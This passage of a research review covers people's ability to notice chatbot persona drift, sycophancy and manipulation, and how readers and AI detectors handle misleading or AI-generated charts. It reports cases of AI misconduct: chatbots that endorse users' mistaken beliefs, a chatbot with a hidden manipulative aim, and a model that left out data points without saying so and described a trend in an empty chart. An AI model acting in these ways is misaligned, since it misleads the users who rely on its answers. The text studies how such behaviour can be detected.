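The first session was a baseline, with no display for anyone. In the second, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed profile and 80 to an updating one. Those without a display saw only a list of the traits and their definitions. The fixed profile was a circular chart of the trait scores, calculated from the character's instructions before the chat began. The updating profile recalculated the chart after every turn and added a *drift panel*, a graph of one trait's score over the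 conversation. Clicking a point on the graph scrolled the chat to the matching message.

The updating version also had *drift cues*. After each turn, the software identified the trait whose score had changed most since the previous turn, posted a "Behavioral Swing" notice in the chat and made the matching message, graph point and chart segment pulse. Some trait always changes the most, so unless the software also applied a minimum size, these cues would appear even when the chatbot's behaviour was steady. They could also miss a slow change, since a trait could move by 0.05 in the same direction on each of ten turns, or 0.5 in total, without ever being the largest swing. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their cues compare each turn only with the one before and suggest tracking changes over the whole conversation.

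Earlier displays of this kind showed different information. TalkTuner, the dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), showed 19 people the chatbot's internal guesses about their demographics. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn showed a fixed profile to people writing instructions for their own chatbots. Those participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, measured against the internal scores. The profile raised their trust but did not change how they revised their designs. Pataranutaporn said of that result in MIT's *3 Questions* (2026) that "transparency alone is not enough."

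### How far the ratings were from the scores

The error measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. After dividing the ratings by ten, so that they also run from −1 to +1, the researchers calculated

RMSE = √(sum of (rating − score)² over the six traits / 6)

A participant who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. A participant who is right on five traits and off by 1.2 on the sixth has almost the same error, 0.49, because squaring the misses gives large ones more weight.

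The table shows the average error in the first session, when nobody had a display.

| Ratings and the score they are compared with | Assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, starting score | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat, starting score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, average score over the chat | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat, final score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants' ratings became less accurate by this measure after ten minutes with the chatbot. Comparing them with the starting score is a little unfair, since participants were supposed to rate the conversation they had just had. But their error was also higher against the average and final scores than it had been before the chat.

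These errors are very large. Clicking at random on a scale from −10 to +10 would give a typical error of about 0.61 even if every true score were zero, and a larger one otherwise. Participants placed traits on the correct side of zero only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than those without one. When error was measured against the average score over the chat, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations (d = −0.36), so a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than one without about 60% of the time. The first session's published means and test statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.17. If the spread was similar in the second session, the displays reduced the error by about 0.06, or roughly a tenth.

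The updating display beat the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations on the same measure. Together, the two results imply that the fixed display reduced error by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no display, and the updating one by about 0.5. The benefit was mostly among people who chatted with the role-play character, whose traits had been harder to judge in the first session.

The benefit of updating the display is less certain than the benefit of having one. Karny and colleagues compared ratings with scores in four ways, and the updating display was significantly better in only one (p = 0.037). They argue that this comparison, which used the average score over the chat, best fits what they asked participants to rate. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister their analysis, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

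### Confidence without a display

People who never had a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. People with displays showed no significant rise in either. Karny and colleagues interpret this to mean that the displays reduced overconfidence.

The pattern is plausible, because chatting gives people a feeling of familiarity that a display can contradict. However, the rise in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046), and a significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The trust result is also the opposite of that in the 2025 study, where people who saw the profile trusted the chatbot more. Both results could be right, since the tasks were different, but together they make it hard to predict how such a display would affect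 trust in a real product.

### An internal score as the answer key

All these errors are distances from a score that the researchers calculated inside the model. Nobody independently judged how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot's replies were in the participants' conversations. A large error could therefore mean either that people misjudged the chatbot or that the score does not measure what people mean by words like "empathetic".

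The 52% figure makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Most people should be able to tell without a display whether an assistant is being toxic or respectful, or romantic or platonic. If they disagree with the score about half the time, as they would by chance, the zero point may be in the wrong place for some traits. Moving it would change which side of zero the chatbot falls on, even if its replies stayed the same.

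Karny and colleagues have a serious reason to prefer the internal score to a judgement of the text. A model might give in to a user's bias without any sign of it in the reply, and a judge who sees only the reply would miss it. For example, a chatbot that withholds an objection to a business plan can produce the same friendly paragraph as one that has no objection.

They also tested the score by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 sets of instructions per trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores closely followed the requested levels (R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits). Three people, including one author, rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were off from the intended level by about one level on average. This is good evidence that the score reflects the level requested in the instructions. But the raters judged the instructions, not the replies, and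 the test didn't cover long conversations in which the user's own messages also affect the score.

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on their own internal measure depended mostly on the user's latest message. In simulated chats by Karny and colleagues, a message written to draw out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, while one written to draw out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant resisted flattering the user or the score missed the flattery, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which.

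Their third argument is that such directions affect behaviour. When Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant character, harmful replies to one set of manipulative prompts fell by nearly 60%. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the stronger the activity along an "evil" direction, the more evil a judge scored the replies, though this was in a model trained to show that one trait.

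A direction in a model's internal state can influence its behaviour and still predict it poorly in a particular conversation. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a model's internal position after one turn and its rate of harmful replies in the next was 0.39–0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. When they asked a model to play an angel or a demon, the two were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon gave more harmful replies. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), changes that brought a model's internal state equally close to a target persona differed in how strongly that persona showed in its writing.

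### Kind replies with an unempathetic score

Suppose a participant finds the chatbot's replies kind while its score is on the unempathetic side. If the score is right, a warm tone has misled the participant, which is the sort of mistake the display is meant to correct. But the participant may have judged the replies correctly, because the software calculates the score before the model writes the reply, and a model that starts in a "detached" state can still write something considerate. The participant and the score could also both be right, since a chatbot slightly below the midpoint between extreme compassion and extreme coldness could seem kind by ordinary standards.

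By the error measure, this participant would be wrong in all three cases. They would also be rated as better calibrated if they abandoned a correct reading of the replies and adopted the score.

Participants with displays could do this because they saw the measure the researchers graded them against. When they made predictions in the second session, the chart of starting scores was next to the rating form. The displays had their largest effect on these predictions (d = −0.49), as one would expect if some people copied the chart.

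However, most people did not copy it closely. A perfect copy would have brought the error almost to zero. The displays also did not help people place traits on the correct side of zero more often after the chat, even though the updating chart showed the side for each trait. Practice does not explain the smaller errors, because the control group did the same two sessions. The updating display's advantage was also on the average score, which participants could not read directly from the current chart.

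People may instead have learned from the displays to give less extreme ratings. Suppose the score is −0.2 and a participant would normally rate the trait +0.8, an error of 1.0. If seeing short bars on the chart leads them to choose +0.3, the error falls to 0.5, but they are still wrong about the direction. Someone who left every slider at zero would also have a small error whenever the scores were small. Karny and colleagues report that the displays improved the size of people's ratings but not their direction, which fits this explanation. Publishing the error of an all-zero response would show how much of the improvement less extreme ratings could explain.

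### Checking against something the display does not show

For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two chatbots, one that endorsed users' mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them. Twenty-four students used both to fix faulty machine-learning programs. They did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions, but 71% said they noticed no difference between the two. At most seven people noticed, and the students were comparing two separate chatbots, so the result is little evidence of whether people would notice a shift within one conversation. The study does show that people can miss sycophancy when the evidence for it is in the replies. A larger study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found something similar in people's written reflections, where about 7% of those who had used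 a sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a non-sycophantic one.

Researchers can also judge a display by its effect on users, which tests more than whether they can copy numbers from a chart. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants saw labels that identified and explained manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, such as flattery. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no labels. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results can't rule out that the labels also make people reject honest advice.

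The DISARM pilot suggests that people may rarely use drift panels. Its 12 participants rarely used a detailed side panel and preferred short tags attached to the messages, so Smith and colleagues removed the panel. Karny and colleagues' participants rated the drift panel as fairly helpful (4.96 out of 7) but found the updating display less clear than the fixed one. They had also been told to judge traits, which gave them more reason to study a panel than someone seeking advice would have.

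Participants rated how strongly the chatbot showed each trait, but never had to say whether or when it had changed. The experiment therefore does not fully support Pataranutaporn's statement to MIT that people with the updating display become better at "recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior".

In a direct test, the software would secretly replace the instructions of a frank assistant with those of a sycophantic one halfway through the chat for half the participants, then ask everyone whether anything had changed. Judges who had not seen the scores would read the transcripts to confirm that the replies had shifted. This should be feasible, as an AI judge in *ConvoDrift* (2026) agreed closely with human annotators about whether the tone of a conversation had changed (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some participants would also see an updating display of scores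 from somebody else's conversation. If they report the changes on the display but miss those in the replies, the display is influencing their answers without helping them judge the chatbot.

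## Distorted charts in tests of chart readers

Readers can often find the fault in a distorted chart without outside information, because the axis labels show how the designer drew it. Before anyone could ask an AI for a chart, researchers were already drawing distorted charts and testing whether readers found the faults.

### Four distortions in numbers

A *truncated axis* does not start at zero. Suppose one clinic treats 50 patients a day and another treats 52, which is 4% more. If the bars start at 48, they are 2 and 4 units tall, so the second is twice as tall as the first. With a baseline of b, the ratio of the heights is

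(52 − b) / (50 − b),

which is 1.04 at a baseline of 0, 1.2 at 40, 2 at 48 and 3 at 49. The statistician Edward Tufte measured such exaggeration with a "lie factor", the change shown in the graphic divided by the change in the data. Here it is 100% / 4% = 25.

An *inverted axis* has its lowest values at the top, so if deaths rise from 500 to 700 to 900, the line goes down. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) reproduces a real example from 2014, in which gun deaths in Florida seem to drop after the state's 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law, when they had actually risen.

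*Two mismatched vertical scales* can make a small change look bigger than a large one. Suppose a shop's sales rise from 100 to 110 while complaints double from 20 to 40. The sales line climbs the full height of the chart if the left axis runs from 100 to 110, but the complaints line climbs only a tenth of the height if the right axis runs from 0 to 200.

A *selective time range* leaves out inconvenient years. If sales over four years were 100, 160, 150 and 140, a chart that starts in the second year shows a fall of 12.5%, while the full series shows a rise of 40%. Every plotted value is correct and the axis may start at zero, but readers can't work out the first year's figure from the chart.

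The first three are among the 12 types in Misviz, a collection of 2,604 real charts that Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, assembled to test automatic detectors. About 70% of the charts are misleading. These are the other nine types:

| Type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Bars or slices do not match the numbers printed on them |
| 3D effects | Perspective changes the apparent size of bars or slices |
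| Inappropriate pie chart | The slices are not parts of one whole |
| Inconsistent bin sizes | Groups cover unequal ranges, such as ages 0–10 and 11–40 |
| Discretised continuous variable | Colour bands make 49 and 51 look very different |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Evenly spaced labels read 10, 20, 40, 45 |
| Inappropriate line chart | A line joins unrelated categories |
| Inappropriate item order | Dates are out of sequence |
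| Inappropriate axis range | The range is so wide or narrow that it hides or exaggerates a trend |

Misrepresentation is the most common distortion, appearing in 32% of the charts, followed by 3D effects (14%) and truncated axes (9%). Tonglet and colleagues left out charts that mislead without breaking a design rule, such as those that show incomplete data.

### What the CALVI test found

CALVI is a multiple-choice test of how well people read and reason about misleading charts. Ge and colleagues gave it to 497 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions about misleading charts, drawn at random from a bank of 52, and 15 about ordinary charts. The bank covered 11 distortions and nine chart types. Its charts were on fictional subjects so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

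Each question about a misleading chart had at least one wrong answer that a misled reader would choose. One question showed a bar chart of a water bottle's price at two stores, with an axis running from $34 to $40. Participants had to give the lower price as a proportion of the higher one, choosing from 17%, 25%, 50% and 90%. With both prices in that range, the lower must be at least 85% of the higher, so only 90% could be right. The smaller answers would appeal to someone who compared the bars' heights.

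Participants correctly answered 39% of the questions about misleading charts and 80% of those about ordinary charts. The published examples have three or four options, so random guessing would get about 25–33% right. Someone who distrusted every chart could not do well on the whole test, because "cannot be inferred" was never the right answer for an ordinary chart.

The 41-point gap does not isolate the effect of distortion. There were only 15 ordinary charts, most of them corrected versions of misleading ones, so many misleading charts had no ordinary counterpart. Some questions about misleading charts were also harder because participants had to conclude that the chart could not be used to answer them.

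Since participants saw different sets of misleading charts, Ge and colleagues used a statistical model to compare the questions:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong readers from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals −b has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

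By this measure, the three hardest distortions were

- overplotting, where so many marks overlap that some of the data disappears
- missing data, where the chart implies that there are values where none exist
- missing normalisation, where the chart shows totals but the reader needs rates.

For example, one map showed the number of infections in each region, and the question asked which region had the most per 1,000 people, which nobody could work out without the populations. The easiest distortions were misleading annotations and axis labels in a jumbled order, which a careful reader can see on the chart. The hardest ones require the reader to realise that something is missing. However, this ranking is based on few questions for some types of distortion, because overplotting appeared only in scatterplots and missing normalisation only on maps.

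Selective data was not among the three hardest, but it may be easier to spot in CALVI than in real life. One chart showed book prices from 1997 to 2012, but the question asked about the trend from 1960 to 2020, so test takers could work out which years were missing. A newspaper reader who saw the same chart under a headline about rising prices would not have that clue.

### A right answer without noticing the distortion

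CALVI's questions are about the data in distorted charts. A wrong answer shows that someone misread the chart, but researchers have to infer whether that person noticed the distortion. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026), which compares ways of testing chart skills, incorrectly describes CALVI as a test in which participants identify design errors.

That inference is often reasonable. In a trial run, Ge and colleagues asked 30 people to explain their wrong answers, and the vast majority of those who had chosen the misleading answer still did not recognise the distortion. But two questions in the main study show that whether people answer correctly does not always match whether they notice the distortion.

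In the first, 141 people saw a rising line under a title that described the number of tourists as decreasing. Asked about the trend, 134 (95%) correctly answered that it was increasing, but most of them had not noticed at first that the title contradicted the line. Ge and colleagues removed the question from the final test because it did not measure whether people could resist a misleading title.

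In the second, 124 people saw a pie chart in which one brand's slice was labelled 40% but took up more than half of the circle. They were asked whether that brand had more than half of the market. Based on the label, 86 people answered "no", and 22 answered "yes" based on the size of the slice. Only 16 chose "cannot be inferred", which Ge and colleagues counted as correct because the label and the slice conflicted.

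A participant could notice this contradiction, decide that the printed number was more trustworthy and still get the question wrong, as some people did in the trial run. The answers alone therefore could not show whether people had missed the contradiction. In the main study, few of those who trusted either side of the contradiction mentioned it, so the low score mostly reflects a failure to notice.

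Researchers could measure both by first asking people about the data, then asking them to describe anything unusual about the chart, and finally asking whether it is distorted. They would also need undistorted charts to measure the false-alarm rate. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* asks people to critique a chart, which is closer to measuring detection, but the request itself prompts them to report faults.

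### Truncated bars after a warning

Noticing a truncated axis may not be enough to undo its effect. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which people perceived differences between bars as larger when the axis did not start at zero. The effect persisted after they had learned how truncation works.

Across all five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. If truncation made no difference, about half still would, because random variation would raise some people's judgements and lower others'. The 83.5% includes both people who had been taught about truncation and people who had not, and it counts effects of any size, so it does not measure how much teaching reduced the exaggeration.

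Skill with graphs did not predict how strongly truncation affected people. Doctoral students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, but only when nobody had warned them. Similarly, in CALVI, questions about truncated or stretched scales separated strong readers from weak ones relatively poorly, although people who did well on ordinary charts generally did better on misleading ones.

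Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2020), found that people judged differences to be larger when the axis was cut, even when the chart itself marked the cut.

These experiments measured how large a difference seemed to participants, and such judgments are not always right or wrong. A rise in body temperature from 37°C to 39°C is only about 5%, but a chart that made it look small would mislead a nurse. Correll and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a scale that reflects which differences are meaningful. A participant who reads both values correctly may still rate the difference as large because the chart's scale makes it look important.

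The effect of truncation also depends on the task. Long and Kay (2024) found that truncation did not harm people's judgements of the difference between two bars, but that some truncations harmed judgements of relative growth. If the bars show 50 and 52 patients at two clinics, a reader can see the gap of two at least as easily when the axis starts at 48. Readers go wrong when they treat the heights as proportions and conclude that the second clinic is twice as busy.

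Truncating the axis may also have a weaker effect on line charts than on bar charts. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues showed people a line chart with either a normal or a truncated axis. Truncation did not significantly change people's opinions about the trend or their estimates of the increase, but the chart's subject did affect their opinions. A bar's length represents the whole amount only if the axis starts at zero, whereas a line mainly shows change. Readers may also be more used to seeing lines on axes that do not start at zero.

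### Annotations, redrawn charts and access to the data

Software can mark the fault on the chart instead of warning readers in general terms. *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* (Lo and Qu, 2024) describes a tool for line charts that Arlen Fan and colleagues published in 2022. The tool works out the axes and data from an image of the chart, then checks them against design guidelines. If it finds a violation, it highlights the misleading part and adds a corrected version or an explanatory note.

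Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to bar charts and more kinds of distortion with ChartChecker, a browser extension. Users wanted a list of the misleading features and a comparison between the original chart and a recommended one. For the two clinics, they would see the original chart, with one bar twice as tall as the other, beside a recommended chart with bars of nearly equal height. They would not have to correct the distortion in their heads, which Yang and colleagues' participants found hard even after being taught.

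There is still little evidence that these tools work. Tonglet and colleagues note that earlier user studies of such checkers were small and that people corrected the software's chart misreadings by hand. Those studies can show whether a correct annotation helps, but not what happens when the software misreads an axis and puts a false warning on a good chart.

Redrawing the axis also cannot fix a selective time range, because the missing values are not in the image. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) instead examines adding lines that put the selected data in context. It also cites evidence that people mostly keep their first impression of a misleading chart even when the chart attracts many rebuttals. An annotation shown with the chart should therefore be more likely to work than a later correction.

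Printed values give readers some access to the data, and participants' answers to the pie chart questions in CALVI suggest that people use them. In the market-share question, 69% of participants followed the label and 18% the size of the slice. In a similar question about car ownership, 131 of 146 people followed the labels and only seven the slices. Labels of "50" and "52" on the clinics' bars would let readers work out the 4% difference, though the bars might still leave an exaggerated impression. A data table that included the missing years would also expose a selective time range.

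### Automatic detectors and their false alarms

A detector has to read a chart correctly before it can warn anyone. Tonglet and colleagues tested AI models that can interpret images, giving each model definitions of the 12 distortions. They also built a rule-based checker that extracts the axis labels and their positions, then looks for six of the distortions. They tested both approaches on the real charts in Misviz and on charts they had generated from public data.

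The table shows the share of charts each detector flagged. The figures for honest charts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Real, misleading | Real, honest | Generated, misleading | Generated, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 90% | 31% | 69% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 77% | 51% |
| Rule-based checker | 20% | 27% | 50% | 1% |

On real charts, GPT-4.1 had an overall accuracy of 84.1% and GPT-o3 83.5%. Flagging every chart as misleading would have been about 69% accurate, because most of them were. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, flagged 96% of the misleading charts, more than either GPT model, but it also flagged about 75% of the charts that were not misleading.

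False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use. If 50 out of 1,000 charts in a news feed were misleading, then at the rates in the table, GPT-o3 would catch 45 of them but also flag about 295 honest charts, so only about one warning in eight would be correct. Readers who checked a few warnings would have good reason to ignore the rest.

The results on real charts may also be too favourable. The honest charts came from an online forum for attractive data graphics, while the misleading ones came from collections of bad charts, so a model could score well partly by telling polished charts from ugly ones. The generated charts mostly lack this clue because the same software drew both kinds, and both GPT models did considerably worse on them. Tonglet and colleagues suggest another reason for the lower scores: the generated charts often have many axis labels to read.

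The rule-based checker showed the opposite pattern. It almost never flagged an honest generated chart, but among real charts it flagged a larger share of the honest ones than of the misleading ones. Tonglet and colleagues had trained its axis reader on generated charts, and it could not handle the variety of real designs. This kind of checker would work much better in a charting program, which already has the axis data and could warn the designer before publication.

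Detectors are even less reliable at explaining what is wrong with a chart. GPT-o3 named exactly the right distortions in 58.8% of the misleading real charts. About half of a sample of GPT-4.1's errors came from misapplying the definitions, such as reporting two vertical scales because a chart had two lines. When Tonglet and colleagues asked the largest Qwen model to draw a box around the fault, its boxes averaged 13.1% overlap with boxes drawn by people, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. Annotations based on the model's boxes would often point readers to the wrong part of the chart.

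Both GPT models in the table are now well behind the best available. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, tested GPT-5.4 and 15 open models on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 with charts, half of them misleading. In all conditions but one, they told the models that a chart might be misleading. They conclude that the models have a basic ability to identify misleading elements, but that this ability depends on the prompt. Lo and Qu had found a similar weakness in older models, which became less accurate as the prompt listed more possible faults.

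Blasilli and Angelini also compared the models' explanations of why a chart seemed misleading. The explanations were similar in meaning whether or not the chart was actually misleading, so a reader would struggle to recognise a false alarm without checking the axes and the data.

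## Flawed charts and diagrams made by generative AI

An AI that makes a chart also selects the data and how to combine them, so users have to check those choices as well as the axes. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT gave two participants nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings with opposite trends, because it had averaged each year's figures in one chart and added them up in the other. If a studio releases 10 films with an average budget of $30 million one year and 20 films averaging $20 million the next, for example, the average budget falls by a third while the total rises from $300 million to $400 million.

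### Novices making charts with ChatGPT

Lee and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 who had no training in data science or design and no experience with charting tools, including Excel. Each received a dataset about films or cars and three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres typically perform better. They could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked. After each task, they wrote down three to five findings and filled in a survey. Three of the researchers then examined all 178 charts from the 60 sessions.

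The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that did not suit the data, such as scientific notation for money (68), and truncated axes (50). Twenty-two charts were unusable, and another 20 supported little or no interpretation. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand," although the charts they received averaged 2.4 flaws each.

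These ratings may be more reasonable than they look, because many of the flaws could be harmless. For four of the six tasks, the researchers' preferred design was a line chart or scatterplot, which doesn't always need an axis that starts at zero. Participants wrote down only 11 factually wrong findings, or about 4–6% of the total if everyone wrote three to five per task. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems, but this does not show that the flaws caused the mistakes. The average chart had nearly two flaws, so most of the correct findings probably came from flawed charts too.

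### What participants took as signs of quality

In interviews, seven participants gave ChatGPT's ability to follow their prompts as a reason to trust it, and eight mentioned how clear the charts looked. Both are weak signs that a chart is correct. A chart of either averages or totals would fit a prompt for "budgets over time". ChatGPT also failed to follow instructions in 12 sessions, usually by fulfilling only part of a request. For example, one participant asked how fuel efficiency had changed across models and regions, and the chart left out the models. A chart that looks clear has no overlapping marks, but it can still contain a wrong calculation or leave out data.

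Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output, but Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, such as asking for the equations behind a chart. Participants mostly reacted when something looked wrong, and often could not fix it. Of 16 attempts to remove visual clutter, 11 failed. One participant said that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem, although it suggested optional improvements to 30.

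Participants who took more control did not get clearly better charts. In the 37 sessions where they specified parts of the design or questioned the output, charts averaged 1.59 flaws, compared with 1.33 in the other 23 sessions. (Both are below the overall figure of 1.89, so the researchers presumably counted or averaged flaws differently here.) The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but every unusable chart came from the 37 sessions. Some of these participants may have asked for designs that did not work, and others may have started giving detailed instructions only because their first chart was bad.

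If charts looked better, their appearance would be an even weaker guide to their accuracy. When the researchers gave the 60 opening prompts to other models, the charts averaged 0.72 flaws with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.05 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first replies. But Claude sometimes left out data points without disclosing it, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart. Readers can easily spot an empty chart, but they can't tell by looking at a scatterplot that a few cars are missing.

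### What natural flaws add and what they cost

The flaws in this study weren't planted, so they reflect the mix that novices encounter in practice, including flaws that their own requests helped cause. Thirteen of the 20 participants wrote at least one prompt that was ambiguous or asked for something unworkable, such as a different colour for each of 700 items. Tests with planted failures can't easily reproduce flaws that begin with a participant's request, because experimenters usually prepare the faulty chart beforehand.

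The study has no detection rate because participants did not have to list the flaws they saw. It also had no comparison group with flawless charts. If such a group had also rated its confidence at about 3.7, the flaws would have made no difference to confidence, whereas a rating of 4.5 would mean that participants with flawed charts had sensed something was wrong.

The count of flaws also depends on the judgement of three researchers, who settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed beforehand. A follow-up study could regain experimental control by taking flawed charts from these sessions, correcting half, and randomly assigning new participants to the flawed or corrected versions.

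### Errors planted in diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants in the United States watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project plans, each with three to seven connected boxes. Participants saw a sketch of the intended diagram and somebody's prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers planted one, three or five errors for each person, in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Afterwards, participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

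Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote a prompt. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, since a lower bid can make them miss a price worth paying and a higher one can make them overpay. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time, and does not mind risk, should bid $0.30.

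| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Mean bid | Success rate implied by the bid | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the drop was much smaller than the tool's record would justify. The success rate they saw fell by 40 points from the first row to the last, while the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12 points. People who saw nine successes out of ten also bid far less than the $0.45 that record would justify. They may have relied on the tool too little, or they may have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write a good prompt.

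Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to do more damage than errors on complex ones, because people would find them more surprising. Mean bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. An exploratory analysis did find the expected effect among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

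The experiment measures reliance after people have learned about errors, not whether they can find hidden ones. A participant who overlooked a missing arrow would still have learned the failure rate from the summary. The novices using ChatGPT had no such summary, so errors they overlooked gave them no reason to rely on it less. An experiment that removed the summary and asked participants to judge each diagram before they bid would measure both detection and later reliance.

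### Analysts checking an AI's work

The 16 dashboard experts interviewed for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) expected dashboard authors to spend more of their time evaluating AI output, and one of their concerns was the effort this would take.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company check an AI assistant's answers to questions about datasets. In the scenario, an intern had asked the questions and wasn't sure whether the answers were right. The answers came from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. Eight of the ten tasks contained a real error in how the AI had interpreted the request, interpreted the data or done the calculation. None of the tasks tested errors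 in charts.

The interface showed the AI's explanation and code on one side, and the original, intermediate and final data tables on the other. In 41 of 52 reviews, analysts started with the explanation or code, often glancing at the tables for support. Once they noticed a possible problem, they tended to turn to the data. In one task, the AI's list of the five top-rated Nivea products left out those under the brand name "Nivea Men". One analyst noticed the omission and filtered the original table to check individual products. Another saw that the list included products rated below 5, even though more than five products had that top rating, and traced the code to find out why.

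Gu and colleagues' appendix records each review in which an analyst noticed a possible problem, but they do not report a detection rate. The table groups these reviews by the AI's mistake. One task with both a data error and a calculation error is counted under calculation.

| The AI's mistake | Example | Reviews with a problem noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the data | Missed "Nivea Men" products | 13 of 14 |
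| Calculated wrongly | Percentages added up to 100 across the wrong categories | 10 of 15 |
| Misread the request | Counted units returned, not distinct products | 5 of 10 |
| None | | 6 of 13 |

Analysts suspected a problem in 72% of the flawed analyses and 46% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. With so few correct analyses, the standard error is about 0.4, so even this modest ability to tell flawed analyses from correct ones is uncertain. The counts include suspicions that the analyst later dropped, and some suspicions may have been about something other than the AI's actual mistake.

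Misread requests may be the hardest to catch because the code can be a sensible answer to a slightly different question. But only two tasks had this fault, so the low figure could be due to those particular tasks. One analyst who checked the count of returned products worked out what the result should look like from the AI's explanation and code. The result matched, and the analyst accepted the wrong answer, although the match showed only that the AI had done what it described.

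Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. The assumption was wrong, and five of the six analysts noticed a problem. A similar note beside the chart would have made ChatGPT's choice between average and total budgets easier to question.

These analysts probably noticed more mistakes than they would at work, because the researchers told them that the AI might have made some, gave them a flawed example to practise on, and added intermediate tables that Code Interpreter did not normally provide.

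### Showing the steps behind a number

An interface can also show the steps that produced each claim, known as the claim's *provenance*. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a display for a chatbot that analyses visits to shopping websites, described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Suppose the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between filling a cart and checking out. Hovering over the number opens a panel showing that the figure covers mobile visitors from South Africa, that 67.3% of them added an item to their cart, and that 36% reached the checkout. The difference, 31.3%, is a share of all these visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, about 47% (31.3 / 67.3) abandoned it, so a manager who took 31.3% to be the share of filled carts abandoned would underestimate the problem.

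The researchers tested the display with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Each rated ten claims, four of which were false, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Two of the false claims misstated a computed result, for example by changing "1,844 times" to "over 2,000 times". The other two came from an analysis that had skipped a filter. One of these gave email's share of traffic for all ages as its share for people aged 45 to 70.

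| Mean rating | No explanation | Code and its output | Steps, with errors in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

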